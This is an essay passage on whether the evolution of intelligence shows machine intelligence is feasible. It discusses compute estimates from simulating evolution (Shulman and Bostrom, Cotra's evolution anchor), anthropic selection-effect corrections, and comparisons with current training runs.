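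Early AI research also shows that what is easy for evolution isn't always easy for programmers. Animals could see hundreds of millions of years before any of them could do algebra. Yet Moravec reported that a program could already do algebra and calculus better than most people, while progress on seeing, hearing and common sense had been the most disappointing. He blamed slow computers. But according to the note in McCarthy's files, even a billion times more processing power probably wouldn't guarantee human-level intelligence with the ideas then available.

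Engineers might also choose a design that works well at first but can't reach human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom think this could happen in AI as it could in evolution, although people are better than evolution at abandoning one approach and trying another.

### If evolution was lucky

The rarity of evolved intelligence would also not show that machine intelligence is infeasible. Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things relatively hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. As *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* puts it, "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". Evolution can reach a design only through a series of organisms that survive and reproduce, a restriction that engineers don't have.

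To argue that AI is infeasible, someone would need to show that engineers must repeat evolution's improbable step and can't find it more easily. The online essay *Computation complexity of AGI design* attempts something like this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can solve a wide range of problems. It conjectures that the difficulty of finding an AGI program grows exponentially with the program's length. If so, evolution could have found one only by extraordinary luck, and we observe its success because of the selection effect.

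The essay divides human intelligence into a hard part, which appeared by chance in an ancestor similar to a chimpanzee, and an easy part, which natural selection then quickly improved. This account requires only one hard step in the last few million years, so it is compatible with the timing evidence.

But the argument depends mostly on the conjecture about algorithms. In reply to a comment, the essay's author accepted that finding an AGI program might be exponentially hard in general while human-level intelligence remains feasible with practical resources. Another reader objected that engineers need only a program that works, not the shortest one. The evolutionary record is compatible with the conjecture but provides little evidence for it.

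Even if the conjecture is true, people could still copy the hard part from the human brain, according to the essay. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, is fairly sympathetic to SIA and agrees that octopuses are evidence that intelligence evolves easily. But because of his doubts about selection effects and the complexity of evolution, he treats the evolutionary argument as secondary and relies mainly on brain emulation. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, we will be able to simulate it closely, and a close enough simulation will be AI.

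Brain emulation doesn't require engineers to repeat the search that produced the brain, so its feasibility doesn't depend on p. It does depend on how much of the brain's detail they would have to copy. Chalmers thinks people will probably be able to simulate single cells and the connections between them very well before 2100. He allows another century for simulating any remaining structure that matters to intelligence, and one more for simulating a body and its surroundings.

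## Using evolution to estimate the computing power required

Engineers who couldn't copy the brain might still repeat the evolution that produced it in a computer simulation. Some writers use the computing power this would take as an upper limit on what human-level machine intelligence requires. The limit holds if the simulation would work, though a cleverer method might need far less. Shulman and Bostrom, who call this the argument from evolutionary algorithms, estimate how much computing power the simulation would take.

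Some of the published figures are rates, meaning the number of operations a computer performs each second, and others are totals, meaning the number it performs over a whole run. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as adding two numbers. A computer that performs 10^16 operations per second performs about 3 × 10^23 in a year.

### The rate needed for a one-year run

Shulman and Bostrom count only the activity of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. They start with the world's 10^19 insects and assume each has 10^5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly, although most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10^24 neurons, which they multiply by ten to cover other animals, such as small crustaceans, birds and mammals. Humans hardly affect the total, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in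 total.

To get through a billion years in one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than life did. The required rate is therefore

10^25 neurons × operations per second for each neuron × 10^9.

The computing power needed to simulate each neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. The last two columns of the table follow from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs.

| Model of the neuron | Operations per second, per neuron | Rate for a one-year run | Total operations |
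|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple model of each neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical model | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Detailed model of each neuron's parts | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

Their paper gives the range as 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The upper figure agrees with the inputs, but the lower one should be 10^34. At 10^31, a computer would have to simulate each neuron with only one operation every 17 minutes.

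The larger figure also fits better with what Shulman and Bostrom say about future computers. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, performed 10^16 operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. They say that even a century of such progress wouldn't close the gap. At that pace, computers would reach 10^31 operations per second in almost exactly a century, 10^34 in about 120 years and 10^44 in nearly 190.

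Engineers could avoid much of this computation, because evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence. Much of natural selection acted on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that are always fatal keep recurring. In very dangerous places, animals die before the benefits of being able to learn can outweigh the drawbacks. Engineers could instead set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests, and might not need to simulate an animal's whole life to find out how clever it is. Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether such changes would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Since the argument may require a reduction of as many as 30, they don't claim that it succeeds.

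### Cotra's evolution anchor

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) uses a similar calculation to help predict when "transformative" AI would become affordable. Transformative AI is AI with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. The report compares six estimates of how much computation it would take to train such a system using the methods of 2020. Cotra calls the estimate based on evolution the "evolution anchor".

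Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out her calculation as

10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second each × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 operations.

The calculation uses the figure for a nematode, a tiny worm, for every animal. According to the passage reproduced by Sempere (2022) in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, today's seven billion humans would contribute about 7 × 10^24 operations per second. That is nearly as much as the 10^25 in the calculation, but there have been billions of humans for only a tiny part of the past billion years.

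Cotra's 10^41 is a total, while Shulman and Bostrom's corrected low estimate, 10^34, is a rate. Converted to a total, their estimate is 3 × 10^41. Both calculations assume that all the world's nervous systems together perform about 10^25 operations per second, and the results differ only because Cotra rounds down the number of seconds in a billion years. With the misprinted 10^31, the two estimates would have seemed to differ by a factor of about 300.

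The evolution anchor gives the highest estimate of Cotra's six. Three of the others depend on the "horizon", which is roughly how long a system must act before anyone can tell how well it did.

| Anchor | Median total |
|---|---|
| What a human brain computes while growing up | 10^27, or 10^28 after an adjustment |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^31 |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
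| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to decades | 10^38 |
| Evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 |

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10 per cent. Ahuja and Schmidt describe it as a "soft upper bound", assuming that human design methods are at least as efficient as natural selection.

One reason to call the 10^41 estimate soft is that it omits the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, as Sempere objects. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that a computer able to run the video game Minecraft would perform 5 × 10^27 operations in a billion years, and one that simulates the Earth's atmosphere would perform 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible beside 10^41, but a single copy of Minecraft couldn't hold 10^21 animals. If each animal needed as much computation as one copy, the total would be 5 × 10^48. Ahuja and Schmidt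 also report a blogger's estimate of 10^60 for a molecular-level simulation, and think even that is probably too low. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that engineers would need such a realistic simulation, since a purpose-built environment could reward abstract reasoning more directly.

Ege Erdil started instead from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. Physics limits how much computation a given amount of energy can support, and after allowing for various inefficiencies he arrived at a total of 10^45. Ahuja and Schmidt assume that living things compute no more efficiently than the human brain or body, which lowers the limit to between 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40. They acknowledge, however, that simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself, so the Sun's energy doesn't limit the computation needed to simulate an environment.

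### How selection changes the bound

These totals cover evolution on one planet, where it produced intelligence. If evolution does so on only a fraction p of such planets, engineers would need 1/p independent simulations on average to succeed. If p is one in a million, Cotra's total rises from 10^41 to 10^47. For a 95 per cent chance of success, they would need about three times as many simulations.

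Erdil proposed this correction in an online discussion, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. He added that selection effects make it very hard to put a useful lower limit on p, so the corrected total could be arbitrarily large. That is true under SSA with a reference class of civilisations. Someone who accepts SIA already thinks p is fairly high and needs a much smaller correction.

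But engineers don't have to repeat every step that makes p small. Let r be the chance that evolution gets from the first nervous systems to human-level intelligence. The correction should be 1/r, which can be much smaller than 1/p because p also includes the chance of all the earlier steps. Suppose p is 10^−20 because life almost never begins, but r is one in ten. Engineers would then need about ten runs and 10^42 operations, whereas dividing by p would give 10^61. We can't put a lower limit on r either, because the last part of this path may have been extremely improbable.

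A participant in Erdil's discussion, whom Ahuja and Schmidt identify as John Schulman, gave another reason for a smaller correction. He argued that N separate runs are far less useful than one run that lasts N times as long. Erdil then worked out the difference with the hard-steps model, in which the chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available. If the chance on one planet is 10^−20, a single run must last about 10^(20/n) times as long as Earth's history to have roughly even odds:

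| Hard steps | How many times longer the run must be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 |
| 2 | 10^10 |
| 6 | About 2,000 |
| 10 | 100 |

Erdil used ten steps, which gives a factor of only 100. Ahuja and Schmidt summarise the correction as zero to six orders of magnitude, for a total between 10^41 and 10^47.

This range is too narrow. Our arrival date suggests two to six hard steps, for which the correction is between about 2,000 and 10^10. The formula also works only if the steps are about equally hard. If there were two steps, with chances of 10^−2 and 10^−18, the run would have to be roughly 10^18 times as long, and we can't tell from the dates of the steps whether this was so. On the other hand, Erdil took the 10^−20 figure from the grabby civilisations model, where it is the chance that a planet produces a civilisation that expands. If most civilisations never expand, p is higher and the correction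 is smaller.

A longer run does better because it keeps each step it has completed. Engineers could presumably get the same benefit from short runs by saving their successes. Suppose two steps are needed, each with a one in a thousand chance per run. Engineers who started from the beginning every time would need a million runs on average. If they saved the first population to complete step one and started all later runs from copies of it, they would need only about 2,000. But they would have to recognise that population, which might be difficult if the first step did not visibly change behaviour.

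Erdil also suggests that no correction may be needed if the abilities that matter for general intelligence evolved in the last few million years, because apes became humans too quickly for the change to have been a hard step. He is unsure about this argument, and the dates still allow one hard step in that period.

### What developers have achieved with less computation

According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of xAI's language model Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The K computer would have needed about 1,600 years to perform that many. Cotra's evolution anchor is 200 trillion times larger. Grok 4's total is much closer to her estimate for a human brain's first 32 years, which is about 10^24 operations, or one five-hundredth of Grok 4's total.

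Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, a training run would reach 10^41 operations in about 20 years. Raising the requirement a millionfold to correct for selection effects would add about nine years. These figures only illustrate scale, since spending, chip production and electricity supply would all have to keep pace. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra underestimated the growth of "effective compute", which also accounts for better algorithms.

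There may be larger training runs that nobody outside the companies knows about. For some models whose developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates the computation from scores on standard tests, as it explains in *models over 1e25 flop*. We can't use those estimates to show how much ability a given amount of computation produces, because making them requires assuming a relationship between computation and test scores.

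In 2020, Cotra called programs that predicted a programmer's next few words of code "a little bit useful". Language models now write whole programs, solve difficult mathematical problems and hold long conversations, and all of this took far fewer than 10^41 operations. One participant in Erdil's discussion concluded that estimates based on evolution deserve no further attention because they failed to predict the success of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Erdil replied that the evolution anchor was only an upper bound, and that progress so far was not strong evidence against general intelligence needing about 10^40 operations. An ability that a machine has gained with 10^26 operations doesn't need more, but the bound could still be relevant to abilities that no machine yet has.

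Language models are now better evidence than evolution that machine intelligence is feasible, partly because this evidence isn't subject to an observation selection effect. Researchers would still have existed to see their networks fail. Suppose someone had given language models a one in two chance of learning to write programs if good algorithms are easy for engineers to find, and a one in a million chance if they are extremely hard to find. The models' success favours the first possibility by 500,000 to 1, and she can conclude this without choosing between SSA and SIA. Their success is direct evidence only about the abilities they have shown, and good performance on a test may partly reflect similar examples in the training data.

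The same success is hardly any evidence about p. People designed these systems and trained them largely on human writing, so the systems learned from the products of an intelligence that had already evolved. The inhabitants of a planet where intelligence evolved could build the same systems from the same kind of data whether p were 10^−20 or one half, so the likelihood ratio between those values is close to 1.

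If simulated populations with very simple nervous systems repeatedly evolved high intelligence, without human examples to learn from or designers to guide them, that would be evidence that r is high, at least in environments like the simulated ones. It would not show how often life begins or how often it evolves a nervous system.
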